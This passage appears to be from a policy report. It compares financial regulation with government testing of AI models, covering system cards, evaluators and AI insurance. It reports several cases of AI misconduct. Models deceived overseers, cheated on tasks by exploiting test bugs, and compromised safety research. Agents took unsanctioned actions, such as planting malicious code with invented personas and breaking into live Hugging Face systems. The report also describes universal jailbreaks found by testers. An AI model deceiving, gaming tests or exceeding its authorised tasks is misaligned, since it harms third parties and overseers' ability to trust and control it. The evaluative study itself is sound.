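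Deniz Igan, who discussed the paper at a Federal Reserve conference, raised the more serious problem that analysts were already leaving the medium-sized banks before 2015. Some of the loss may therefore have been an old trend continuing, and because the loss was only 5 per cent, even a modest trend could account for a meaningful part of it. Igan (2021) also doubted that small banks were a good comparison, and thought forecasts might have converged because analysts now had a better common benchmark. Heitz and Wheeler report similar results when they compare with banks above $50 billion, which partly answers the objection about size but not the one about the trend.

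Both findings can be right. The Fed collects detailed confidential data on the largest banks' loans, so its results gave analysts information they could not have worked out themselves. A medium-sized bank's account of its own risks is closer to what its analysts were already selling. Heitz and Wheeler describe a model by Philip Bond and Itay Goldstein that predicts this difference. In that model, people do less research when a regulator discloses what they were studying and may do more when it discloses what they cannot study. A government measurement of what an AI model can do with its safeguards removed resembles the Fed's results, since customers never get that version. An official score for how accurately a model summarises documents would compete with work that customers and private evaluators already do.

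### When private tests copy the official one

Banks could keep testing themselves but learn less from it. Til Schuermann, a specialist in bank risk, argued in the Wall Street Journal in 2013 that banks had strong reasons to build models that mimic the Fed's, because a bank whose forecast differs from the Fed's has to explain why. If banks and their regulator use similar models, they will tend to miss the same new risks.

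Flannery and colleagues could check only a related worry, that banks might change their lending to suit the test. They looked at whether a bank lent less in a category where the Fed predicted larger losses than the bank did, and found no consistent pattern between 2013 and 2015. But they had only the totals for each type of loan, so they would have missed a bank that swapped one kind of risky mortgage for another.

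The question has come up again because banks will soon see more of how the Fed's test works. The Federal Reserve (2026) completed rules on 30 September that require it to ask the public each year to comment on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's two latest results, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the rules and warned that the test would lack credibility.

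Publishing test methods makes private testing cheaper, but it also helps the firm being tested prepare. A bank can do little to improve its existing loans in the week before a stress test, but an AI developer that knows the exact questions can train a model to answer them. The case for publishing methods is therefore stronger than the case for publishing questions.

### A test with no published grades

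CAISI reports its findings to developers and not to the public, and a 2024 banking exercise worked in much the same way. The European Central Bank (ECB) asked 109 banks how they would recover from a cyberattack that had breached their defences, and made 28 of them run an actual recovery test. The ECB gave each bank its own findings and published only a general summary.

Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplining digital risk*, compared banks that lagged behind on cybersecurity with their peers, before and after the ECB announced the test. The laggards raised their cybersecurity investment by about 80 per cent relative to the others, and the increase was larger at those under the most intensive supervision. The official test led banks to do more of their own security work without any investor or customer seeing a result.

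Some of the 80 per cent rise may have happened anyway, since laggards tend to catch up, and the rise may be modest in money if the starting budget was small. Spending on security also isn't the same as paying for independent testing. And the ECB can order a bank to hold more capital, whereas CAISI has no such power over a developer. The response was strongest under close supervision, which suggests that this power mattered.

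### What supervisors and markets each know

The harm done by crowding out depends on the quality of the private judgement that is lost. *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) compares government supervisors' confidential assessments of large American banking groups with the opinions of bond rating agencies and the stock market. It examines which of them anticipated changes in a bank's condition, using data from 1989 to 1992, when American banks were failing in large numbers.

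Supervisors and rating agencies each had information that would have improved the other's forecasts. Supervisors' assessments were only weakly related to stock market measures. They generally predicted changes in a bank's performance less accurately than either stock or bond market measures did, unless the supervisors had recently inspected the bank in person.

Berger and colleagues think that differing incentives explain part of this. Supervisors and bondholders worry about failure and gain nothing when a bank does unexpectedly well, while shareholders care about good surprises too. That would also explain why supervisors and rating agencies were useful to each other.

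The exception for recent inspections is the more useful finding here. Supervisors have an advantage just after they inspect a bank, but it fades. *How Might Financial Market Information Be Used for Supervisory Purposes?* explains that examiners developed ways to monitor banks between visits because a bank's condition can deteriorate quickly. AI developers replace their models every few months and adjust safeguards in between, so an official result on a model could go out of date sooner than a bank examination.

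Confidential results can still reach the market. In "The Information Content of Bank Examinations" (1998), Allen Berger and Sally Davies found that share prices fell after downgrades in supervisors' secret ratings but changed little after upgrades. They suggest that banks announce good news early and release bad news only when an examination forces them to. Developers who receive CAISI's findings are likewise free to publicise favourable results and keep quiet about poor ones.

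### Credit ratings in the rulebook

Private rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until the 1970s, their grades had a limited role in federal rules. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, changed how brokers calculate whether they have enough capital. In this calculation, brokers must mark down the value of the bonds they hold, in case prices fall before they can sell. The SEC let them use a smaller markdown for bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization".

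SEC staff decided which agencies qualified, and Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch did. Without the status, a new agency had trouble winning the customers that would help it qualify. Other regulators then adopted the same category. Under one later rule, described in a Mercatus Center history of the agencies, a bank had to hold capital worth 1.6 per cent of a mortgage security rated AA or better, and 4 per cent for one with a lower rating. On $100 million of securities, the better rating reduced the required capital by $2.4 million. This illustrates the regulatory licence, since the bank could hold less capital whether or not the rating was right.

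*Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) compared ratings that agencies assigned before and after the SEC's action. Firms rated after it were more likely to default or suffer other financial trouble than firms given the same grade before it, which suggests that the agencies had loosened their standards. The effect on defaults was stronger for smaller firms. Fewer people follow these firms, so an agency risks less of its reputation by rating them generously.

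The published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, measures the change at Baa, Moody's lowest investment grade, where a rating was worth most to its holder. Firms that started at Baa after 1975 were 19 per cent more likely to drop into the speculative grades below it than firms that started there before. If 20 in every 100 Baa firms had dropped under the old standards, about 24 would have dropped under the new ones.

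The SEC's rules applied everywhere at once, which makes their effects hard to isolate. The decade after 1975 brought high inflation, two recessions and expensive borrowing, which hurt weak companies whatever their ratings, and probably hurt small ones most. The rules also raised the value of a rating and protected the agencies from new competitors at the same time, so the comparison can't show which of these changes caused the harm. It does fit the model by Opp, Opp and Harris, in which an agency examines bonds less carefully once rules make a high rating valuable enough.

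After the 2008 crisis, in which rating agencies had given top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules and exposed rating agencies to heavier penalties for bad work. *Fed Regs Fail* (2015), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, summarises a study by three Rutgers economists of corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012. They concluded that fear of penalties had made the rating agencies excessively cautious and their ratings less accurate. This finding is about the penalties, and does not show the effect of removing ratings from the rules.

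Insurance provides a better test of removing ratings from regulation. Beginning in 2009, state regulators stopped using ratings to set insurers' capital for mortgage securities and instead paid two asset managers, Pimco and BlackRock, to estimate the losses on each security. Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found in "Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking: Replacing Ratings" (2013) that by 2012 insurers needed $3.7 billion of capital for their structured securities, compared with $19.4 billion under the old system. The reform replaced one outside opinion with another, on terms that suited the insurers, and did not require them to examine the securities more closely themselves.

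Private reliance on credit ratings also outlasted official reliance. "The Use of Credit Ratings in Financial Markets", a working paper by Ramin Baghai, Bo Becker and Stefan Pitschner, examined the written instructions that bond fund managers have to follow and found no decline in the use of ratings after the crisis. Investors and managers had been writing ratings into their own contracts, which a change in federal rules did not affect.

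### Guaranteed deposits

Market discipline is the pressure that investors, creditors and customers put on a firm by watching its risks and responding to them. Depositors can exert it on a bank by demanding more interest or moving their money. Deposit insurance gives them less reason to do either, because the government or a public fund repays them if the bank fails.

In *Market Discipline and Financial Safety Net Design* (1999, final version 2004), Demirgüç-Kunt and Huizinga compared countries with and without explicit deposit insurance, using the interest individual banks paid and how fast their deposits grew. If depositors monitor banks' risk, riskier banks should have to pay more interest and attract less money. They found that deposit rates still reflected risk in many countries, but that explicit insurance lowered the interest depositors required and weakened this market discipline.

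Countries that adopt deposit insurance differ from those that don't, often because they have just had a banking crisis, so comparing them can mislead. *The Impact of Explicit Deposit Insurance on Market Discipline* avoids this problem by studying one country, Bolivia, when it introduced insurance that covered different shares of different deposits. Market discipline fell significantly where insurance covered more than 60 per cent of a deposit and disappeared where it covered 100 per cent. Most of the discipline had come from large depositors.

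The buyer's rule shows why a guarantee has a stronger effect than a good test result. Suppose a company keeps $200,000 in a bank that has a 2 per cent chance of failing, and the company would lose 30 per cent of the money if the bank failed. Its expected loss is $1,200, so it should examine the bank's accounts if a proper check costs $500 in staff time and would reliably show whether the bank will fail.

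| Situation | Expected loss | Worth a $500 check? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance and no official result | $1,200 | Yes |
| A good official result halves the chance of failure | $600 | Yes |
| Insurance covers 60% of any loss | $480 | No |
| Insurance covers all of it | $0 | No |

A good test result only lowers the estimated chance of failure. A good enough result could lead the company to stop checking, but a depositor with ten times as much money would still check. Full insurance removes every depositor's financial reason to check, however bad the bank is.

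Karas, Pyle and Schoors, in *Deposit Insurance, Market Discipline, and Bank Risk*, studied Russian banks before and after the country introduced deposit insurance for households but not for firms. Market discipline weakened more at banks that relied heavily on household deposits than at banks that relied on firms' deposits. The banks that relied on households also took more risk afterwards and failed more often.

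People may fail to check a bank even when their money is not guaranteed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, more than nine-tenths of its deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000. Its customers had good reason to examine the bank, but most did so only in its last days. Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against it, which depositors could not see. The government then repaid all depositors in full, so depositors at other banks may reasonably conclude that they are protected beyond the legal limit. The episode revived an old debate over how generous deposit insurance should be. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt (2024) review that debate in *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline* and stress that the effect of insurance depends largely on its design and on the quality of a country's institutions.

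No government promises to pay for losses caused by an AI model it has tested, so official testing alone should weaken buyers' checks less than deposit insurance weakened depositors' checks on banks. That could change if buyers came to believe, as Silicon Valley Bank's customers may have, that the state would step in when something went badly wrong.

### Inspecting the auditors

Listed companies pay private auditors to examine their accounts, and investors depend on the result. Until 2002 American accounting firms reviewed one another's work. After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. It inspects firms every year if they audit at least 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors check some of a firm's audits to see whether it gathered enough evidence for its opinions. The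 law requires the board to publish a report on every inspection, but the board leaves out some criticisms of firms' internal quality controls.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, asked whether inspections of auditors made investors trust company accounts more. When a company announces profits above forecast, its share price rises more if investors believe the figure, so a larger reaction to the same surprise indicates more trust. Inspections reached companies at different times, depending on their financial year-end, their auditor and the date of the inspectors' visit (Chicago Booth, *2015-16 IGM Year in Review*). Gipper and colleagues could therefore compare, in the same month, companies inside the new system with others still outside it, which helps separate the effect of the inspections from the effects of the many other changes Congress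 made in the same law.

Investors reacted more strongly to earnings news after oversight began, and trading around annual reports also increased. These results show that investors trusted the accounts more, but not that the accounts had improved.

Some governments, including China's, refused to let American inspectors examine the auditors of companies listed in New York. Phillip Lamoreaux's "Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?" (2016) compares these auditors with auditors in countries that allowed inspections. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The prospect of inspection alone seems to have improved audits.

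Nemit Shroff found in "Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections" (2020) that companies whose foreign auditors had been inspected by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) raised more money from outside investors and invested more. Daniel Aobdia and Shroff found in "Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share" (2017) that foreign auditors gained 4 to 6 per cent in market share after the board published a report on them. Companies were apparently willing to move to an auditor that a public body had examined. This is the clearest measured case in finance of public checking raising demand for private checking, though some of the gain came at the expense of auditors the board hadn't inspected.

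Oversight also drove some auditors out of the market. "The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality" (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) reports that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those firms were of lower quality on average than the ones that stayed, so investors probably lost little. Similar exits would do more harm in AI, which has few independent evaluators.

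All of this depends on investors trusting the inspectors, and there is now some reason to doubt them. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, examines the board's latest reports on the four largest firms. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 per cent of the audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 28 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, the overall rate for 2025 would have been between 14 and 17 per cent.

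Kramer calculates a 1 in 14,000 probability that the overall fall was due to chance. The firms may have improved, but the SEC under President Trump had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private before the board publishes them. Kramer suspects that someone removed findings, but admits that this is speculation about a secret process.

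As with restaurant hygiene scores, investors can't tell real improvement from leniency. Kramer suggests that clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee the auditor, should ask for the draft findings and compare them with the published ones. The law does not stop audit firms from sharing the drafts. Twenty years of public inspection have given these private clients better questions to ask and a new reason to ask them.

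### Facts, rewards, guarantees and inspections

These studies suggest that private judgement is most at risk when a public body changes what people stand to gain or lose. Full deposit insurance left depositors with nothing to lose if their bank failed. The SEC's rules rewarded investors for holding rated securities whether or not the ratings were accurate, and the agencies' ratings apparently became more generous. In both cases, people responded sensibly to new incentives, and the effect did not depend on anyone misunderstanding an official verdict.

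Publishing facts did less harm. The largest banks gained analysts after the Fed began to publish detailed results. The only study that found a loss estimated it at about one analyst in twenty, and that loss occurred where banks published information that analysts were already working on. Inspecting private auditors did the most to strengthen private assurance, because it made their opinions more valuable to investors and gave clients a reason to seek out auditors that the public body had inspected.

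The US government's testing of AI models carries no guarantee, and no publicly known rule rewards a model for having been tested. While that remains true, the evidence from finance suggests that the testing will probably displace little private checking by investors. It is also unlikely to produce the gains that followed audit inspections, because CAISI examines the models and not the private evaluators whose assessments customers might buy.

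## Has government evaluation reduced private testing of AI models?

No published study has measured whether AI companies test less once a government starts testing their models. The closest equivalent to finance's analyst counts and inspection records is the system card, a document in which a developer describes the safety testing of a new model. If government testing were displacing private testing, outside evaluators would appear in fewer cards or test fewer risks, companies' own tests would shrink or become outdated, and independent evaluators would lose work or access. These declines should be largest in hacking and biology, where governments do most of their testing, and smallest in subjects they rarely test, such as medical advice.

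Model cards are a rough record of testing because developers write them and choose what to include. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares several reports with STREAM, a checklist of what a developer should disclose about a biology or chemistry test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. Developers also describe the same benchmark differently. The cards are therefore fairly good evidence of who tested a model, but poor evidence of how much testing each tester did.

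### The independent evaluators

METR, a non-profit, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete by itself. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model deceives the people overseeing it or hides what it can do. SecureBio, also a non-profit, tests models for knowledge that could help someone cause an epidemic. Irregular, a company, tests models' hacking ability, and Gray Swan sells tools for attacking AI systems.

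Few private testers can work without the developer's help. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and relies on donations. It does accept free computing, as Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, and it gets OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Evaluators without such a relationship are often denied full access. Developers presumably pay commercial testers, but outsiders rarely see the terms.

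Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. Plants in Gujarat had similar influence over the auditors they chose and paid, who passed plants that should have failed.

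AI evaluators have still sometimes delivered unwelcome results. In May 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic included this advice in the model's system card and released a later version that it said had largely fixed the problem. In 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often on METR's tasks, for example by exploiting bugs in the test, and declined to treat its own headline measurement of the model as reliable. OpenAI summarized this in its system card and added a more favorable explanation, that the model may have become more persistent and better at following instructions.

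### Who tested what

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* is dated 8 August 2024, three weeks before CAISI announced its first agreements, so it is a fair baseline for OpenAI's testing before the company had an agreement with an American government tester. OpenAI already used more than 100 outside red-teamers, and METR and Apollo ran further tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5 a year later, METR and Apollo were still testing its models, along with CAISI, UK AISI, SecureBio and the firm now called Irregular.

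OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 has one section on CAISI's work on biology and another on its work on hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, has four sections on UK AISI's work and none on CAISI's. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. The table lists only the testers that developers or later accounts name, so others may also have tested these models.

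| Model | Private testers | Government testers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | METR, Apollo, over 100 individual red-teamers | CAISI had no agreement yet |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular | CAISI, UK AISI |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, Irregular | CAISI, UK AISI |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | METR | UK AISI; CAISI reportedly |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | METR, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, four unnamed firms | UK AISI |
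| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, September 2026 | METR | US organisations, reportedly; not UK AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, four unnamed firms | UK AISI |

Government testing does not appear to have displaced private testing in this list. OpenAI used more private testers after governments began testing than before, and it kept using them in subjects that governments also test. SecureBio's biology tests and Irregular's hacking tests appear alongside government tests in 2025. SecureBio's tests still appear in July 2026, when CAISI's biology section no longer does. Google had a similar mix before it signed with CAISI in May 2026. When it announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named UK AISI, Apollo and two security firms, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among those who had examined the model.

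The tests also overlap less than their titles suggest. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, in a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps. The model completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Irregular asked it to find unknown flaws in software and hardware now on sale, and it solved 19 of 197 challenges. Irregular judged it about as capable as GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, whereas UK AISI reported a clearer improvement. A developer that dropped one of these tests because it had the other would have lost information.

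The September card does show some narrowing of outside testing, though not the kind that crowding out predicts. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its own framework. The card's hacking section includes outside results only from Irregular, whereas in July it also included results from UK AISI. UK AISI's section on breaking the safeguards is also gone, as is METR's section on whether a model could speed up AI research. UK AISI still tested whether overseers could follow Astra's reasoning, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* mentions tests of the model's behavior by UK AISI and Apollo.

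A government body and a private evaluator both had a smaller role in testing over the same eight weeks. If public testing had been replacing private testing, the government body's role would have grown as the private evaluator's shrank. A shared cause, such as a short test period, is a better explanation.

### Findings credited to one government and not the other

Transformer reported in July that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

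The evidence supports the claim about OpenAI. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's safeguards that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It found some for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and they didn't seem to reduce the model's abilities. OpenAI describes these jailbreaks as a group and doesn't list them. It says that it worked to reproduce and block the ones UK AISI reported, and that UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

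Anthropic's system card includes UK AISI's results, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research institute Simula. The review highlights UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which is a fault in the model's conduct rather than a security hole. Simula's researchers complain that Anthropic gave this finding little prominence beneath a reassuring headline, and that OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.5 contain comparable declines.

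CAISI's absence from the card is weak evidence that it found nothing. In a September 2025 post about its work with the two institutes, OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The April 2026 card has the two CAISI sections. By July, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, though Transformer's sources said that testing had continued. A developer might well have left CAISI's findings out of its card for the same reason, although no public document shows that officials asked for this.

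The credits present UK AISI's work as findings, never as approval. UK AISI "found" or "judged" something about a particular test, and a limitation usually follows. It concluded that GPT-5.6 could attack small company networks with weak defences if it had already been given a way in, and noted that real networks are larger and more complicated. In the Astra card, UK AISI makes no claim about whether overseers can monitor the model overall. Anthropic's summaries of METR's testing, by contrast, use it to support the company's own conclusions. In June, Anthropic wrote that METR's testing was consistent with the company's conclusion that Mythos 5 remains well below Anthropic's human engineers at AI research, and in September it used similar wording for Fable 5.1.

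Four private firms and UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards, which helps show whether government testing adds anything to private testing. The firms attacked the safeguards for more than a month from 3 June and, like UK AISI, could see the reasoning of the automated monitor that decides what to block. OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything the firms found. It does not give the number of jailbreaks they found, so it is unclear whose attackers were better. But the government testers were still finding new jailbreaks after rounds of repairs. The private firms' results alone would have been more reassuring.

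### When the developer says no

Government testers depend on developers' consent as much as private testers do. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic has not explained the decision. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that the US government will be the only one reviewing such models.

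The refusal came weeks after UK AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents during its tests. Seventeen involved Mythos 5, in a set of 122 runs. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled Anthropic's cyber safeguards. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both the security controls and the model, and paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened containment.

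That pause is the most direct case on record of government testing leading a developer to cut back outside testing. An official test went wrong, and the developer became warier of letting outsiders run tests of that kind. Trust in official results played no part. The pause was part of a wider review of Claude's security testing, so the British incident was probably not the only reason for it. It is not known whether the paused work belonged to private firms, governments or both.

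METR still tested the September release, so a private evaluator kept its access when the UK government lost its own. This suggests that Anthropic does not treat private and government testing as interchangeable. If anything replaced UK AISI's work on Mythos 5.1, it was more likely testing by the American organisations that had access to the model.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI reported spending over 700,000 hours of Nvidia A100 chip time on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards, equivalent to roughly 1,000 chips running for 29 days. The best universal jailbreak it found succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after repairs. The published figure for Astra is 200,000 hours. OpenAI says this lower figure covers only one measured part of the work, leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, and reflects more efficient attackers. The totals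 are therefore not a reliable measure of testing effort.

In July OpenAI ran six sets of hacking tests on its models. By September it had retired three of them, two because recent models solved nearly everything in them, and added three others. It also had its own experts supervise Astra as it tried to break into a browser and an operating system without help. The number of biology tests rose from seven to ten, though OpenAI was running two of the ten for the last time. The company has been spending money to replace outdated tests, which is the opposite of what we would expect if government evaluation were displacing private testing.

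Anthropic's internal testing has grown too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the company added a 24-hour review of whether a model acts as its developers intend (its alignment) before letting staff use it widely as an agent. That review was too short to bring out the most worrying behaviour, which the company's researchers found only later, during monitored internal use.

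Private tests can also still stop a release. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. The Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's decision to stop a flagship product because of its own tests suggests that it has not handed its judgement over to the government. This is one decision, though, and the public knows about it mainly from what the company chose to tell reporters.

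Microsoft has said that CAISI's work complements its own testing. This is consistent with the other evidence, but the statement is weak evidence because any company in its position would say the same, whether or not it was true.

The opposite danger is that developers rely on their own tests when government testers have not finished. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its own outside red-teaming had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks it had verified. OpenAI released the model even though UK AISI had not been able to test the final version properly.

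### How much assurance there is to lose

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

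- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice in AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a view of risk across the company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- AAL-3 is not yet technically or organisationally possible.
- AAL-4 isn't possible yet either. An auditor at this level could rule out significant deception by the company.

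Some of the 48 people listed on the paper work for METR, Apollo and other groups that would gain from more auditing, and being listed does not mean that a person endorses every claim. The paper's assessment of current practice still looks right. The GPT-5.6 testers had better access than an ordinary customer, and METR drew on incident reports that OpenAI shared. But each tester examined one model for a few weeks, and OpenAI wrote the public account, so the testing was at AAL-1 with occasional elements of AAL-2.

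Private assurance is at the lowest level, so government testing has little to displace, which may partly explain why the cards show no fall in private testing. Whether government testing slows progress to AAL-2 is harder to answer. In principle it shouldn't, because CAISI and UK AISI mainly test models and do not audit a developer's governance or security. But a company that has let a government test its model may feel it has done enough to open itself to scrutiny. Nobody has evidence either way.

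### Competition for people and time

Government testing could reduce private testing even if nobody relied on the government's results, because both need the same few specialists and access to the model in the short period between its near-final version and its release.

A developer with 30 days before launch and enough engineers to help three outside teams at once could accommodate nine ten-day tests. If government bodies took three of those places, private evaluators would have six. The federal framework's offer of up to 30 days' access would make this worse if developers kept private evaluators waiting until the government had finished. If everyone tested at the same time, the number of engineers available to help would still limit the number of tests.

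There is some evidence that testing time is short. UK AISI told OpenAI that limited time had restricted the depth of its work on Astra, and it couldn't complete the tests in which the model works as an agent. OpenAI's system also failed to supply summaries of the model's reasoning consistently, with up to 80 per cent missing in long simulated attacks, which made some of the testing time less productive. Nothing shows that UK AISI's involvement left private testers short of time too. For GPT-5.6, the four private firms had over a month while UK AISI was also testing.

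If anyone is making it hard for evaluators, including government ones, to hire specialists, it is the AI developers. Hatheway writes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector and that most researchers able to evaluate advanced models work for the companies building them. Transformer notes that CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models, and the director whom the White House removed in April came from Anthropic. Governments, developers and evaluators therefore recruit from the same pool, but an office with an allocation of $10 million a year can't have hired enough people to cause a shortage. Taylor (2026), who helped set up the American institute in 2023, writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the institute needed teams inside and alongside the laboratories, but its small team had neither the funding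 nor the access to do this.

That could change with more funding. UK AISI is already several times CAISI's size, and a draft bill in Congress would authorise $100 million for CAISI. A sudden expansion would require CAISI to hire many people quickly, and losing five people would harm a non-profit evaluator with a few dozen staff far more than it would harm OpenAI. Useful evidence would include job moves between evaluators and government institutes, and the number of days each outside tester had with a model, which developers know for every release but seldom publish.

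### Why the record cannot settle the cause

Between August 2024 and September 2026, private testing, government testing and the dangers being tested for all increased. In 2026 alone, the number of challenges solved in Irregular's 226-challenge hacking test rose from 34 by GPT-5.6 Sol to 86 by Astra. Gains like these give companies and the government reason to test more, regardless of what the other does. Private and government testing would therefore look like complements even if government testing slightly reduced private testing. The cards can't show whether private testing would have grown faster without CAISI.

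Incidents also make it harder to tell how government evaluation has affected private testing. Taylor describes a system using OpenAI's models that found a security hole during a test of its hacking ability that summer and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then imposed strict controls on its training and tests. Once it judged that Astra might reach the Critical level, it added alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. The September card shows more internal testing than the July card, but the accident is a likelier cause of the increase than the government.

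Researchers cannot compare government-tested developers with a similar one that no government has tested, because none exists. All five American companies with CAISI agreements are at or near the front of the field. Chinese developers and small companies differ from them in what they build, what they disclose and which laws apply to them.

The agreements started at different times, two in August 2024 and three in May 2026, which is some help in estimating their effect. Researchers studying inspections of audit firms used the same kind of staggered start, but they could compare thousands of listed companies, and here there are five developers. UK AISI had also already examined models from Google, one of the later three, before its agreement began. CAISI stopped publishing within weeks of the second group signing, so anyone repeating the comparison would be measuring the effect of secret tests,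 which may be quite different from the effect of published ones.

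## How insurers, buyers and investors judge AI models

Developers see CAISI's findings, but insurers, buyers and investors usually don't. Evidence of how they decide comes from the policy wording insurers file with regulators, the conditions large buyers write into contracts, and the prices investors put on companies. This evidence is more reliable than surveys of their intentions, and so far it contains almost no mention of government evaluation.

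### Pricing a policy without past claims

A car insurer prices a policy from millions of past claims. It multiplies the chance that a certain kind of driver crashes by the usual cost of a crash, then adds its expenses, a profit and a margin for unexpected losses. AI has produced few claims, and a model updated in March may behave differently from the version that caused a claim in January.

Insurers that do sell AI cover use tests to make up for some of the missing claims history. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that they often base a policy on simulations of how likely the system is to make errors, which amounts to an audit of the product.

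Suppose a retailer's chatbot holds a million conversations a year. Testers run 10,000 simulated ones, and in 5 of them the bot promises a refund that the retailer doesn't offer. That rate implies 500 such promises a year. If one in 50 leads to a claim and the average claim costs $4,000, the expected loss is $40,000, and the insurer might charge $70,000. But the test measured only the error rate. If one promise in ten leads to a claim instead, the expected loss is $200,000 and the insurer loses money. Even if the test had found no errors in 10,000 conversations, a statistician would still allow for a true rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or 300 bad promises a year.

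Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. The parties agree on an error rate, and the policy pays if the model does worse, so Munich Re has to measure the model before it can set the guarantee. A spokesman told the Journal that the limit is up to $50 million. Armilla, a Canadian company, began in 2021 by selling software for evaluating AI and launched liability insurance in April 2025, according to the British technology trade body techUK (2026).

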